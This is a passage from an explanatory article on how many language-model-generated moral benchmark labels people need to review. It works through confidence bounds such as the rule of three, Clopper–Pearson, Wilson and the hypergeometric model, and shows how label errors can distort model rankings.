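# How many machine-made moral labels must people check to bound the error rate?

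## How people check machine-made moral labels

A moral benchmark is a collection of labelled short texts about right and wrong, such as dilemmas, descriptions of everyday acts or posts from an advice forum. A label may name the value involved ("care", "loyalty"), grade how bad an act is, or record whether a value counts for or against an action. Researchers use these benchmarks to study which values language models favour, and sometimes to train models. Many recent benchmarks use machine-made labels, meaning labels assigned by a language model.

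Teams use machine-made moral labels partly to save money. For *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) paid $1,043.80 to have GPT-4 generate ValuePrism, a dataset of 218,000 values, rights and duties attached to everyday situations. Human review of one tenth of it cost $4,680. Because review is so expensive, most teams run a spot check, in which people review a sample of the labels, often 50 to 200, and the team judges the whole dataset by the result. Statistics can be used to work out how much the sample shows about the thousands of labels nobody read, but only after someone has decided what counts as a mistake.

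### One label from start to finish

In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built Multi-step Moral Dilemmas, a dataset of 3,302 dilemmas that each grow worse over five steps. Starting from written norms of everyday conduct, GPT-4o wrote a chain of five connected situations for each norm, with two possible actions in each situation. In one, a village doctor whose patient has a highly contagious disease and refuses to quarantine can isolate the patient by force or respect the patient's autonomy. GPT-4o produced 5,000 chains, and manual filtering removed about a third.

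Three further models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4-Plus) then labelled the actions. Each model received the situation, the two actions and the definitions of six values from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty). The prompt told the model to think through the consequences of each action and pick the single most relevant value. For example, isolating the patient by force was labelled as care, and respecting the patient's autonomy as liberty. The label was the value chosen by at least two of the three models, and people decided the roughly forty cases where all three differed. With two actions at each of five steps, this produced 33,020 labels. The team then repeated the exercise with the ten values of Schwartz's theory of basic human values (security, benevolence, tradition and so on), doubling the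 total.

Wu and colleagues print one example that fits poorly with those forty cases. In it, the three models label the ten actions of a single dilemma, and for two of the actions each model chose a different value. For another action, two models chose care, but the final label is liberty, perhaps because the two actions in a step must carry different values. The example was picked to illustrate disagreement and may not be typical, but it suggests that a vote among models does not replace checking by people.

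A reviewer, a person who spot-checks a sample of the labels, then saw the doctor's situation, the action and the value that the models had given it, and marked whether or not the behaviour aligned with care. The share of labels that reviewers reject in the sample is an estimate of the share they would reject if they read everything.

The dataset is the full set of *N* labels, and the sample is the *n* labels that reviewers judge. A label error is a label that does not meet the stated human standard. The error rate, *p*, is the share of all *N* labels that are label errors, and nobody knows it without reviewing every label. A spot check estimates *p* as *x*/*n*, where *x* is the number of label errors in the sample.

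The true error rate may be higher or lower than the estimate, but for somebody deciding whether to trust a dataset, the danger is that it is higher. The upper bound is the highest error rate that the sample does not rule out, usually at a one-sided confidence level of 95%. If the true rate were above the bound, a random sample would have less than a 5% chance of containing as few errors as reviewers found. For example, if reviewers reject 4 labels in a random sample of 100, the estimate is 4%, but the upper bound, calculated from the binomial distribution, is about 8.9%.

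A sample size is ambiguous unless it is clear what was counted. Each dilemma in Wu and colleagues' dataset has five steps and ten actions, so a sample of 60 dilemmas might mean 60 labels or 600, depending on how much of each dilemma the reviewers saw.

### The standard against which a label is wrong

Reviewers can check a transcription of a street sign against the sign, but they have no such reference for the label "care" on the doctor's decision. Somebody else might call forcible isolation an exercise of authority without being mistaken. A moral label is therefore wrong only relative to a standard, such as one expert's verdict, a panel's majority or a panel's unanimous agreement. Some researchers say explicitly that they chose their standard for convenience. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares human and model ethical judgments, uses the majority label of three annotators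 as a "pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth".

*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) compares language models with human annotators at detecting moral content in text. The models found moral content in posts where the annotators had found little or none. Those labels are errors if the annotators are the standard. But an independent domain expert reviewed a selection of the disputed posts and agreed with the models on most of them, so by the expert's judgment the models were usually right and the annotators had missed moral content. Whether a machine-made label counts as an error can therefore depend on which person's judgment is the standard. The selection included only posts where the models had found substantially more moral content than the annotators had, so it gives no overall error rate for either.

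Writing the rule down beforehand keeps people from choosing whichever standard makes the labels look most accurate. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), whose test items separate moral norms from other norms such as etiquette, has unusually detailed rules. At least two thirds of the annotators (four on a panel of five) must pick the intended answer, and two thirds must sort the item into the intended class. The median moral rating must be at least 2 for a moral item and at most 1 for the others, and fewer than half of the annotators may flag the item as unclear. The rules also forbid choosing between panels of annotators after seeing model results. They were written for admitting items to a test, but would also work for counting errors in a finished dataset with little change.

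Ratings on a scale give an error rate only after someone decides which scores count as wrong, such as 2 or lower on a 5-point scale. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) reports annotators' scores for 290 generated value annotations on posts from AITA, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A score of 1 meant that the assigned value was unrelated to the post or contradicted it, and 5 meant that the value was central to the conflict. The averages were above 4, but they don't show how many labels were wrong, and a minority could still be very bad.

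The wording of the question also affects which labels reviewers accept. Wu and colleagues asked reviewers in the instructions whether the value was the most appropriate of the six, but on the buttons beneath each item they asked only whether the behaviour aligned with it. Forcible isolation, for example, plausibly aligns with both care and authority, so a reviewer who followed the buttons would accept either label, while one who followed the instructions would accept at most one.

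### What the published checks report

Wu and colleagues recruited 12 evaluators, all graduate students proficient in English, and gave them 120 dilemmas, 60 for each theory of values. Three evaluators independently judged each dilemma with a yes or no. Average agreement with the machine-made labels was 80.3% for Moral Foundations Theory and 83.5% for Schwartz's theory. Wu and colleagues describe this as strong concordance. They do not report how they chose the 120 dilemmas or how many labels a majority of the three evaluators rejected.

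The second omission makes a large difference. Suppose that 80.3% is the share of yes votes, which seems the natural reading, so that 19.7% of the votes were no. If the standard is one evaluator picked at random, the error rate in the sample is 19.7%. If it is the majority of three, everything depends on how the no votes fell. Had each of them stood alone against two yes votes, the majority would have rejected nothing; had they come in pairs, it would have rejected 29.6% of the labels. Under unanimity, where a single no is enough, the possible range runs from 19.7% to 59.1%. The corresponding calculation for the Schwartz labels gives 0 to 24.8% under majority and 16.5% to 49.5% under unanimity. So one published percentage is compatible with a sample free of errors and with one in which most labels are errors, and only the votes for each label could narrow this down. (In ValuePrism, where Sorensen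 and colleagues do give both figures, 3% of single votes went against the generated values, but 9% of the values failed to win all three.)

In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people check every machine-made grade in their benchmark. A language model had graded 229 short descriptions of acts from −2 (an extreme wrong) to +2 (an extreme virtue). Three annotators then graded all 229 acts from a written rubric, without seeing the model's grades. The model's grade equalled the median human grade for 207 acts, so 22 labels (9.6%) were errors by that standard. If a difference of one level is allowed, only one label was wrong. Each act also has a label for one of five moral foundations, which may not be machine-made. These labels matched the human majority for 198 of the 229 acts.

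Because people graded every act, these rates involve no sampling and need no upper bound. They apply only to these 229 labels, as judged by those three annotators. Zhang and colleagues could also check whether the errors changed their main finding, that models give extra weight to one extreme virtue. When they regrouped their material by the human grades, the finding held for all ten models they had tested. A spot check does not allow this regrouping, because most of the acts have no human grade.

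Grading an item afresh is slower than ticking a box to approve the machine's label, but it is arguably a stricter test, because the label must match a judgment that people reached without seeing it. A reviewer who sees "care" on the form only has to find that label acceptable.

Other teams have reviewed every item by simpler methods or checked something other than the labels. *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas, had two annotators mark every item as "Qualified" or "Unqualified" and sent split verdicts to value experts. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) compared 90 generated dilemmas with Reddit posts to see whether they resembled real dilemmas. A dataset full of wrong value labels could pass that test. For *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can foresee unethical conduct from its early steps, people rated a fixed number of action sequences in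 each of five domains. The table compares the sizes.

| Source | Items that people checked | People per item | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 120 dilemmas, 60 per theory | 3 | Whether the assigned value fits (yes or no) |
| Zhang and colleagues | All 229 acts | 3 | Their own grade, which the team compared with the model's |
| Sorensen and colleagues | About 3,000 situations (10%) | 3 | Whether each value is relevant and its direction correct |
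| *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* | 290 posts (about 10%) | More than one | How reasonable the label is, from 1 to 5 |
| *PreAct-Bench* | 200 action sequences, 40 per domain | At least 2 | How unethical the sequence looks, from 0 to 5 |
| Chiu and colleagues | 90 dilemmas | The research team itself | Similarity to 30 Reddit posts |

### How dataset builders choose the sample

The same is true outside ethics. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets, for tasks ranging from sentiment analysis to question answering. Of these, 314 reported human annotation or human validation. Only 18% of the publications with human annotation gave an error rate. The survey found 80 error rates, 64 of which came from a subset of the data. The median sample was 200 items, and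 a few very large samples raised the mean to about 1,306.

No publication in the survey gave a reason, statistical or otherwise, for its sample size. Most used a round number such as 100 or 200, or a percentage such as 5%. Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller, and reporting a confidence interval with every error rate.

The survey has less evidence on automatic labelling, and that evidence is worse. Of the 293 datasets without human annotators, 16 came with reports that people had validated the labels. Ten of those reports included an error rate, ranging from 1.4% to 16.6% with a median of 8.55%. These figures may not carry over to moral benchmarks, because the collection dates from November 2022, before language models became common annotators, and most of the labels came from web crawls and matching rules. The collection also favours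 popular datasets from leading conferences, so Klie and colleagues suspect that it makes practice look better than it is.

Klie and colleagues give a cautionary example from TACRED, a dataset that records how the people and organisations named in a sentence relate to one another. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%. A later team inspected every item and found a rate of 23.9%. Klie and colleagues conclude that samples must be large enough, but the small sample size is unlikely to explain the gap. At a true rate of 23.9%, a random sample of 300 contains about 72 errors on average, and the chance of seeing only 20 or so is negligible. Either the 300 items were not a random sample, or the two teams did not count the same things as errors. A sample of 3,000, chosen and judged in the same way, would probably also have given an estimate close to 6.7%.

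## What error rates a check of 50 to 200 items can rule out

Sample size limits what even a perfect spot check can show, though it was probably not what went wrong with TACRED. The figures below assume that a team draws its sample at random from the whole dataset and fixes its standard beforehand, and that its reviewers apply the standard without mistakes. Few published checks clearly meet all of these conditions, and a check that falls short generally proves less than the figures suggest.

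### When reviewers find no errors

The best possible result is a sample with no label errors. If the error rate is *p*, a label drawn at random is correct with probability 1 − *p*. In a large dataset, removing one label barely changes the error rate among the rest, so each draw has almost the same chance of being correct. The chance that all *n* labels in the sample are correct is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is the zero-error case of the binomial model, which gives the probability of each possible number of errors in *n* independent draws.

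At an error rate of 5%, for example, a sample of 50 has a 7.7% chance of containing no errors. About one such sample in thirteen would be clean, so a clean sample of 50 is not enough to rule out a rate of 5%. At an error rate of 10% the chance is only 0.5%, and a clean sample would be very surprising. The upper bound lies between these two rates, at the point where the chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

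If reviewers find no errors in 50 labels, the upper bound on the error rate is 5.8%. The bound is 3.0% for 100 labels, 2.0% for 150 and 1.5% for 200. The same equation gives the sample size needed to rule out a given error rate. Ruling out 5% takes 59 labels without an error, 2% takes 149 and 1% takes 299. A spot check of 200 labels therefore cannot show that fewer than 1% of the labels in a large dataset are wrong, even if reviewers accept every label.

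There is a shortcut for people without a calculator. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*. This is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in a 1983 paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the true risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. They recommend the rule for samples above 30, but it is still close at 20, where it gives 15% and the exact answer is 14%. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in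 Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggests replacing 3/*n* with 3/(*n* + 1.7), which stays within about 1% of the exact bound for any sample of three or more. For 50 labels, 3/*n* gives 6.0% and Browne's version gives 5.8%.

The 95% describes how often the method works. A team that calculates the bound this way for every dataset it builds will get a bound below the true error rate at most 5% of the time. The chance that a particular dataset's error rate is below its bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely high error rates were before anyone looked at the sample.

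### When reviewers find some errors

Clean samples are uncommon even for good datasets. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 100 has only a 13% chance of containing no errors. When reviewers find *k* errors, the upper bound comes from the chance of finding *k* or fewer. The binomial model gives the chance of exactly *i* errors as C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* labels are wrong. Adding these chances from *i* = 0 up to *i* = *k* and setting the total to 5% gives the equation for the bound:

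Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over *i* = 0, 1, …, *k*

The solution is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, proposed in 1934. With *k* = 0 only the first term remains, and the equation is the same as the one for a clean sample. For most other values of *k* it has no simple solution. But Thulin (2013) explains in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that the answer is also a percentile of the beta distribution. For a one-sided bound at 95% confidence, it is the 95th percentile of the distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*, which any spreadsheet can calculate.

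The table gives the upper bounds that follow from this equation.

| Labels checked | 0 errors | 1 error | 2 errors | 3 errors | 5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% | 14.8% | 19.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% | 7.6% | 10.2% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.1% | 3.8% | 5.2% |

In small samples, each error raises the bound a lot. Three errors in 50 labels is an observed error rate of 6%, but the true rate could be as high as about one in seven. A single error in 50 gives a bound of 9.1%, which is higher than the bound for three errors in 100.

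A larger sample lowers the upper bound on the error rate even when the observed share of errors stays the same. One error in 50, two in 100 and four in 200 all give an estimate of 2%, but their upper bounds are 9.1%, 6.2% and 4.5%.

Correcting the errors that reviewers find barely changes the dataset's error rate. Suppose reviewers find three errors among 200 labels from a dataset of 10,000. The upper bound is 3.8%, or about 380 wrong labels. If the team corrects those three, the sample has no errors left, but up to about 380 of the unread labels may still be wrong. The bound for zero errors does not apply, because the reviewers found three.

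### One-sided and two-sided limits

Many publications report a two-sided 95% confidence interval, which divides the 5% risk of being wrong between a lower and an upper limit. The risk that the true rate is above the upper limit is then at most 2.5%, so that limit is higher than the one-sided bound. For zero errors in 100 labels, the one-sided bound is 3.0% and the two-sided upper limit is 3.6%. For four errors, they are 8.9% and 9.9%.

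The choice between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval depends on the purpose. A one-sided bound is enough for deciding whether a dataset is good enough to use, since the concern is usually only that the error rate is too high. Estimating the error rate, perhaps to compare two labelling methods, requires both limits. Researchers should state which kind they report, because "95% confidence" could mean either.

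People checking labels must choose between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval before they see the result. Switching from a two-sided interval to a one-sided bound only when there are no errors, on the grounds that an error rate cannot be below zero, can reduce coverage below the promised 95%. Coverage is the share of samples for which the interval contains the true value. The online calculator on StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals* page made this switch from 2004 until 2007, when its author removed it for this reason. The shortfall can be small. With 100 labels and a true error rate of 3.05%, for instance, switching gives a coverage of about 94.3%.

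### Four methods and where they differ

The Clopper–Pearson method is one of several ways to calculate an interval. The one in most introductory textbooks is the Wald interval, which for a sample share *p̂* = *k*/*n* and 95% confidence is

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

The square root estimates how much *p̂* varies between random samples. The Wald method calculates this variation as if *p̂* were the true error rate. When reviewers find no errors, *p̂* is zero, so the square root is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this interval rules out any errors in the dataset, even if reviewers checked only ten of a million labels.

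The Wilson interval fixes this with a small change. It contains every rate *p* for which the sample share is no more than 1.96 standard errors away, but it calculates the standard error from *p* instead of from the sample. If the true rate were 3%, samples of 100 would vary, and some would contain no errors, so the method keeps 3% in the interval after a clean sample. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

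(*k* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*n* *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) + *z*²/4)) / (*n* + *z*²)

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. A person starts with a prior, a distribution that describes their beliefs about the error rate before seeing the sample, and then uses the sample to update it. The Jeffreys prior has roughly the weight of one observation, half an error and half a correct label. The interval's limits are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the updated distribution, which is a beta distribution with parameters *k* + ½ and *n* − *k* + ½.

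Here are the two-sided 95% intervals that each method gives for a sample of 100 labels.

| Method | No errors | 4 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | 0.2% to 7.8% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 3.6% | 1.1% to 9.9% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 2.5% | 1.4% to 9.2% |

The Wald method also has problems when the sample contains errors. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage of its 95% intervals, which is how often they contain the true rate. With 100 items, the coverage is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6%, but only 91.1% if it is 10.7%. A larger sample can also lower the coverage. At a true rate of 0.5%, it is 94.5% with 591 items and 79.2% with 592.

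The sudden drop occurs because the interval from a sample with exactly one error stops covering the true rate of 0.5%. The interval's upper limit is just above 0.5% with 591 items and just below it with 592. About 15% of samples contain exactly one error, so coverage falls by about 15 percentage points.

Brown and colleagues also point out that, for any fixed sample size, the coverage of the Wald interval falls towards zero as the true rate approaches zero. This matters for spot checks because teams hope for low error rates. If 1% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, 37% of random samples of 100 contain no errors, and the Wald interval for each of those samples is 0% to 0%. Textbooks often advise using the method only when the expected number of errors is at least 5 or 10, but checking that condition requires knowing the true rate.

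Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples, they find little difference between these two and the Agresti–Coull interval, and prefer Agresti–Coull because it is simple. For 95% confidence, it adds two errors and two correct labels to the counts and then uses the Wald formula. Their companion paper, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (2002), finds that Wald intervals are shorter on average than Wilson and Jeffreys intervals only when the true rate is near 0 or 1. Being shorter is no advantage there, because that is where Wald intervals most often miss the true rate.

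These recommendations leave out Clopper–Pearson, which many statisticians consider too cautious. Its coverage is never below 95% but is often noticeably above it, so its intervals are wider on average than they need to be. Thulin gives the average length of the two-sided interval as approximately 2 × 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) + 1/*n*. The first part is the approximate length of a Wald interval, so guaranteeing at least 95% coverage adds about 1/*n*, which is one percentage point for 100 labels and half a point for 200.

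The best method depends on which mistake would be worse. For describing a typical error rate, coverage that averages about 95% is probably good enough, and the shorter Wilson interval is a sensible choice. When a spot check is used to vouch for a dataset, users rely on the error rate being no higher than the bound, so it seems worth accepting a bound one percentage point looser to make it hold at least 95% of the time. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, likewise recommend exact intervals for checking labels, because checking slightly too many labels is better than checking too few. Brown and colleagues' results are also mainly about two-sided intervals, and they warn that one-sided limits behave differently because the binomial distribution's lopsided shape affects them more.

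### Why the bound is not an estimate

When a sample contains no errors, the choice of prior has an unusually large effect on a Bayesian answer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) compares several priors meant to assume as little as possible. For 100 labels with no errors, a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, gives a 95% upper limit of 2.9%, almost the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior gives 1.9%. Priors that put still more weight on rates near 0% and 100% can bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero.

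Winkler and colleagues conclude that people should choose a prior that reflects what they actually know. The usual neutral priors assign a 50% chance to an error rate above 50%, which is rarely believable. In their example, 167 patients have received a new contrast agent for X-rays without a serious reaction, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of such reactions. But the old agent caused serious reactions in only 0.15% of patients. With a prior centred on that figure, the 95% upper bound for the new agent falls to 0.11%.

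Prior knowledge about machine-made labels could just as easily raise the upper bound. Suppose a team has already found 10 errors in 100 labels that the same model gave to similar items, and it gives those results the same weight as new ones. It then checks 50 new labels and finds no errors. The new sample alone gives a 95% upper bound of 5.8%. Combining it with the earlier results gives an expected error rate of 6.7% and a 95% upper bound of 10.3%. But the new dataset may be better, perhaps because the team improved its prompt, in which case the old results should count for less. How much less is a matter of judgment, and an ordinary upper bound at least does not depend on it.

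Winkler and colleagues also warn that an upper bound, though a cautious figure for the error rate, can make a later calculation less cautious, whatever one thinks about priors. Their example is Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme that had already produced about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%. Treating that bound as the actual rate gives less than a 2% chance that the baby had the disorder, while a rate of zero would make the disorder certain. The prior that Winkler and colleagues chose after consulting medical experts gave a 5.3% chance, so using the upper bound had understated how likely the disorder was.

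Suppose a model disagrees with 6% of the labels in a moral benchmark, and the upper bound on the label error rate is 3%. A researcher who treats the bound as the actual error rate might blame half of the disagreements on bad labels. This is a cautious estimate of the dataset's quality, but it could excuse mistakes the model actually made.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three because combining several worst-case figures gives a result more pessimistic than the 5% level suggests. For example, if two random samples of 100 labels from the same dataset are both clean, each has an upper bound of 3.0%, and so does their average. But together they form a clean sample of 200, which has an upper bound of 1.5%. The correct procedure is to combine the counts before calculating the bound.

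### When the sample is a large part of the dataset

The binomial equation does not include the size of the dataset, *N*. This is right for large datasets, where checking 200 labels gives practically the same bound whether there are 10,000 labels or a million. Checking a fixed percentage therefore gives very different bounds for datasets of different sizes. If a 5% sample contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 5.6% for a dataset of 1,000 labels (50 checked), but 0.2% for the 33,020 labels that Wu and colleagues produced for each theory (1,651 checked).

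The binomial model treats every draw as if the reviewer put the label back before taking the next one. Real reviewers do not check the same label twice. In a small dataset this matters, because every label they check is one fewer that could be hiding an error. The exact model for such a sample is the hypergeometric distribution. If *M* of the *N* labels are wrong, the chance of finding exactly *x* errors in a sample of *n* is

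C(*M*, *x*) × C(*N* − *M*, *n* − *x*) / C(*N*, *n*)

The upper bound is now the largest number of wrong labels in the dataset for which the chance of finding so few errors is still at least 5%. For example, reviewers might check 40 labels from a dataset of 200 and find no errors. If 12 of the 200 labels were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be 6.3%. If 13 were wrong, it would be just under 5%. The sample therefore rules out 13 or more wrong labels, and the upper bound is 12 out of 200, or 6.0%. The binomial formula gives 7.2%.

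The difference shrinks quickly as the dataset grows. For a clean sample of 100 from 1,000 labels, the hypergeometric bound is 28 wrong labels, or 2.8%, compared with 3.0% from the binomial formula. The binomial bound is too high in both examples, so a team that uses it may check more labels than necessary.

Klie and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the binomial approximation is acceptable when the sample is less than a tenth of the dataset. They prefer the hypergeometric model because they are considering projects that produce and check labels in batches of about 1,000, where a strict check may need several hundred labels. For the sample sizes in their calculations, the two models agreed well only for datasets above about 5,000 labels. Most of the moral benchmarks in the previous section have thousands of labels or more and small samples, so the binomial table is accurate enough for them.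 A dataset as small as Zhang and colleagues' 229 acts would need the hypergeometric model.

Klie and colleagues also calculated margins of error at 95% confidence for samples from a batch of 1,000. If the error rate is 5%, a sample of 100 gives a margin of about 4 percentage points on either side, and a sample of 200 gives 2.75 points. If the error rate is 10%, the margins are 5.5 and 3.75 points. They consider such estimates too imprecise to be useful, but that depends on the purpose. An estimate of 5% with a margin of 4 points is enough to rule out a terrible dataset, though not to distinguish an excellent one from a mediocre one.

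For very large datasets, the margins are wider still. Thulin's formula gives margins of about 4.8 points for 100 labels and 3.3 for 200, again at an error rate of 5%. Thulin calculates that a team would have to check 329 items to get an interval with a total length of 5 points at that error rate.

### The interval around a published 80%

Wu and colleagues checked their machine-made labels for Moral Foundations Theory on 60 dilemmas, and evaluators agreed with the labels 80.3% of the time. The simplest approach is to treat the check as a random sample of 60 independent items, of which 12 (20%) had label errors. The Wilson interval for the error rate is then about 12% to 32%. The Clopper–Pearson interval is slightly wider, and the one-sided upper bound is about 30%.

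Wu and colleagues stress that agreement with the labels was above 80%. On this reading, that is true of the sample, but agreement across the whole dataset could be between 68% and 88%. The sample does show that an evaluator would probably accept most of the labels. It also makes an error rate below 10% unlikely, so the small sample is not the only problem. A larger sample with the same agreement would have shown more precisely that about a fifth of the labels are errors by this standard.

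For Schwartz's theory, where agreement was 83.5%, the same reading gives about 10 errors in 60 and a Wilson interval of 9% to 28%. The two intervals overlap almost completely. The difference of about three percentage points could easily be chance, so it is not enough to conclude that the models are better at labelling Schwartz's values.

All of this assumes that Wu and colleagues chose the 60 dilemmas at random, which their description does not confirm, and that the standard is one randomly chosen evaluator's verdict rather than a majority or unanimous verdict. It also assumes that the evaluators applied the criteria correctly, because the interval accounts only for sampling error.

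The interval of 12% to 32% depends most on the assumption that there were 60 independent items, one per dilemma. With three evaluators and ten labels per dilemma, one could also count 180 votes or 600 labels. The interval would narrow to 15% to 26% if the 180 votes were independent, and to 17% to 23% if the 600 labels were. Both of these intervals are probably too narrow, because three people judging the same label still check only one label, and labels within a dilemma share a story and may be wrong together. Counting each dilemma once is cautious, but it makes the interval wider than necessary if evaluators judged all ten labels and the errors were only weakly related.

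## How low the error rate needs to be

An error rate of 12% would ruin a dataset for some purposes and hardly matter for others. The tolerance is the error rate at or above which a dataset is unfit for its purpose, so a team can set one only after deciding what the labels are for. It should set the tolerance before drawing the sample, because the tolerance affects how many labels it needs to check. A team that has already found 4 errors in 100 labels, with an upper bound of 8.9%, will also be tempted to decide that anything below 10% is good enough.

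Many benchmarks exist to score and rank models. How much wrong labels distort a ranking depends on how many labels are wrong and on whether the tested models make the same mistakes as the model that assigned the labels.

### Errors unrelated to the tested models' answers

Suppose each label takes one of two values, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable". A model's true accuracy, *a*, is the share of items on which its answer meets the stated human standard. Suppose also that a share *e* of the labels are wrong, and that these errors are unrelated to the model's answers.

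The model can score a point in two ways. It can answer correctly on an item with a correct label, which happens on a share *a*(1 − *e*) of the items. It can also answer incorrectly on an item with a wrong label, because with only two options the model's mistake and the label's mistake are the same. That adds (1 − *a*)*e*, so

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *a*(1 − 2*e*) + *e*

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 86%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 77%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 9. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2*e*), where *e* is the fraction of labels that are wrong. The better model stays ahead on average as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

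A smaller gap is harder to tell apart from chance. At an error rate of 10%, every gap shrinks to 80% of its true size, so the benchmark needs at least 1/0.8² (about 1.56) times as many items to detect the same difference between two models. With more than two options per label, gaps shrink less, because a wrong answer is less likely to match a wrong label. With six options and mistakes spread evenly over the incorrect ones, a gap shrinks to (1 − 1.2*e*) times its true size.

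If all label errors were like this, a tolerance of 5% or even 10% would be low enough for most rankings.

### Errors that one model repeats

Some of the models under test may share the labelling model's mistakes. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 two-way labels. Model A matches 840 of them and model B matches 800, so A leads by 4 points. Suppose also that 30 of the labels are wrong, and A repeats all 30 mistakes while B avoids them. By the human standard, A has 810 correct answers and B has 830, so B is 2 points better.

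In the worst case, every wrong label gives A a point that B should have had, so the measured gap can be off by up to 2*e*, twice the error rate. If reviewers find no errors in a random sample of 200, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.5%. The gap could then shift by about 3 points, which still leaves A ahead by at least 1. If they find none in a sample of 50, the upper bound is 5.8%. The gap could then shift by nearly 12 points, and B could be better by more than 7.

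For a ranking to hold even in this worst case, the error rate must be below half the smallest gap the team wants to report. The table gives this tolerance for a few gaps, along with the smallest sample that could rule out an error rate that high if reviewers found no errors in it.

| Gap between two models | Tolerance in the worst case | Labels to check, with no errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5% | 59 |
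| 4 points | 2% | 149 |
| 2 points | 1% | 299 |
| 1 point | 0.5% | 598 |

Most real cases fall short of the worst one. If A repeats a share *m*ᴬ of the wrong labels and B repeats a share *m*ᴮ, the measured gap between them moves in A's favour by

2*e*(*m*ᴬ − *m*ᴮ)

If A repeats 80% of the mistakes and B repeats 40%, the shift is 0.8*e*. At an error rate of 5.8%, that is 4.6 points, still enough to reverse a 4-point lead. If a model's answers are unrelated to the label errors, it repeats a share 1 − *a* of those errors, and the formula again gives the factor (1 − 2*e*).

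The worst case is most realistic when A is the labelling model itself, or a model trained on similar data or on its outputs, and B is not closely related to it. Even the labelling model may not repeat every mistake, since the benchmark probably words the question differently from the labelling prompt. If all the tested models are about equally similar to the labelling model, they gain similar amounts and the ranking is fairly safe. A team could estimate *m*ᴬ and *m*ᴮ by counting how many of the errors found in the spot check each tested model repeats, but three errors would be too few to estimate either well.

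In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) use a milder assumption for BIRD, a benchmark in which systems turn ordinary questions into database queries. They estimate that 564 of the 1,534 reference answers (37%) are wrong. Correcting one answer can change the gap between two systems by at most 2/1,534. They assume that each correction has this full effect but is equally likely to favour either system, so most of the changes cancel. The standard deviation of the total change is then 2√564/1,534, or about 3.1 percentage points, and a lead must exceed 5.09 points to be significant at a one-sided 95% level. The top-ranked system leads each of the next 20 by less than that.

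If all 564 errors favoured the same system, the gap could move by 73.5 points. For a moral benchmark with 1,000 labels and a 5.8% error rate, the threshold is about 2.5 points if the errors fall in random directions and 11.6 if they all favour one system. Zhou and colleagues describe their analysis as conservative because similar systems gain or lose from the same corrections. This reasoning holds when neither system has a special connection to the labels. But if one of them tends to make the same mistakes as the labelling model, the errors mostly favour that system and don't cancel, so 2.5 points could be far too low.

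### What happened when people corrected the labels

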